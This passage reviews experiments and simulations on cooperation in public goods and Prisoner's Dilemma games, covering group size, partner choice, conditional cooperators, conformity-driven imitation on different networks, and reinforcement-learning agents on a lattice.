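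Group size may matter more for people than the shape of the network. Grujić, Eke, Cabrales and colleagues had groups of two to five people play the multiplayer Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In pairs, cooperation dropped at first and then rose above 80 per cent. The larger groups behaved differently, and the researchers conclude that adding a third player is enough to change behaviour. A likely reason is that answering defection with defection in a pair hurts only the defector, while in a larger group, where each player chooses one action for all partners, it also hurts those who cooperated.

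Letting players choose their partners avoids this problem. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), participants who could often change their links dropped defectors and connected to cooperators, and cooperation remained high. Cooperation failed when they could change links only rarely.

### Conditional strategies that compete for space

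Simulations can also combine conditional cooperation with competition over earnings. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012), players interact in groups of G = 5, and a conditional cooperator of type j contributes only if at least j of the other members are willing to contribute. A calculation for the border between type j players and defectors gives a critical r of G − j, which is 4 for the least cautious type (j = 1) and 1 for the most cautious (j = 4). The most cautious players defeat the defectors at any r.

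A defector can never exploit these players, because they contribute nothing to a pot that includes a defector. When five of them share a pot, each earns r − 1, which is positive in every dilemma. The lattice matters because it lets such groups exist next to defectors. But the model assumes that players can tell who is willing before they contribute and can treat each pot differently. In the network experiments, people saw what their neighbours had done only after the round, and had to choose one action for all of them.

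### Players who follow the majority

Manfredi and colleagues added conformity to the common-pot game with a fixed cost per game. A player draws a random neighbour and copies it with the probability

α × (payoff term) + (1 − α) × (share of the player's neighbourhood that already uses the neighbour's strategy).

The payoff term is zero unless the neighbour earns more. Each of the 1,000 players has its own α, drawn at the start, so some respond mainly to earnings and others mainly to what is common around them. The networks have four links per player on average, and runs lasted up to ten million generations.

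| Network | Earnings only | Earnings and conformity weigh about the same | Mostly conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Collapse or high cooperation at r = 3, cooperators in a large majority from r = 4 | Mostly full cooperation at r = 3, always from r = 4 | Full cooperation from r = 3 |
| Small world | Defectors dominate at r = 3, cooperators from r = 4 | Almost the same | Almost the same, with rare reversals |
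| Scale-free | Collapse or high cooperation at r = 3, full cooperation from r = 4 | Less cooperation at r = 3 and r = 4, no loss at r = 5 | Full cooperation in about half of the runs from r = 3, and in some runs even at r = 2 or below |

On the ring, conformity removes the last defectors. A lone defector among cooperators earns more than its neighbours at all the values of r tested, so it never switches if players look only at earnings. With conformity, a defector that draws a cooperating neighbour also takes into account that four of the five players in its neighbourhood cooperate, and it switches with a probability of 8 per cent even if conformity has a weight of only 0.1.

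On the scale-free network, conformity can make a cooperating hub defect even when it earns more than any of its neighbours. For example, such a hub with 20 neighbours, 12 of them defectors, would never switch if it considered only earnings. With α = 0.5, if it draws a defector, it has a 29 per cent probability of copying that defector, because 12 of the 21 players in its neighbourhood defect. A high r can still make up for this when earnings and conformity weigh about the same. When conformity dominates, a higher r hardly changes the odds that cooperation takes over.

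The ring and the scale-free network performed alike at r = 3 when only earnings counted. Manfredi and colleagues note that, with a fixed cost per game, the lead that scale-free networks had in the 2008 simulations was moderate to begin with and tends to disappear in longer runs.

Their conformists do not closely resemble the people in the experiments. Traulsen and colleagues found that participants cooperated less than half the time even when all four neighbours had cooperated. Conformity is a much better description of people who have just cooperated than of people who have just defected, because the latter do not become more cooperative when most of their neighbours cooperate.

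### Players who learn from their own earnings

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, trained agents on a 200 × 200 lattice, where each agent has four neighbours and plays in the usual five overlapping pots. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that gradually makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected. Each agent observes its own action, how many of its neighbours cooperate and the share of cooperators on the whole grid.

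These learning agents all ended up defecting at every r below 5. At r = 5 results varied from run to run, and from r = 5.1 everyone cooperated. At r = 4.3, on a grid that started with cooperators in one half and defectors in the other, 68 per cent of Fermi imitators ended up cooperating, but none of these learning agents did. About 45 per cent of agents cooperated when they used Q-learning, an older method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action.

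The threshold of 5 is expected for agents that attend to their own reward, since contributing to all five pots changes a player's own earnings by r − 5. At r = 4, an imitator on the lattice can start cooperating because it sees a cooperator with cooperating neighbours earning more than itself, whereas a learner that compares its own results from cooperating and defecting finds that defecting earns more. Simulated players who choose their best reply gain almost nothing from a lattice for the same reason.

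Cooperation among the learning agents depends on how much they explore, and it appeared at r = 4.5 or 4.6 when they were pushed harder towards random actions. Changing the payoffs promotes cooperation more reliably. Yang and colleagues fined each defector 0.5 for every cooperating neighbour, without reducing the cooperators' payoffs. An agent with two cooperating neighbours then gains by contributing when r is above 4, and in the simulations cooperation took over between r = 4.0 and r = 4.3.
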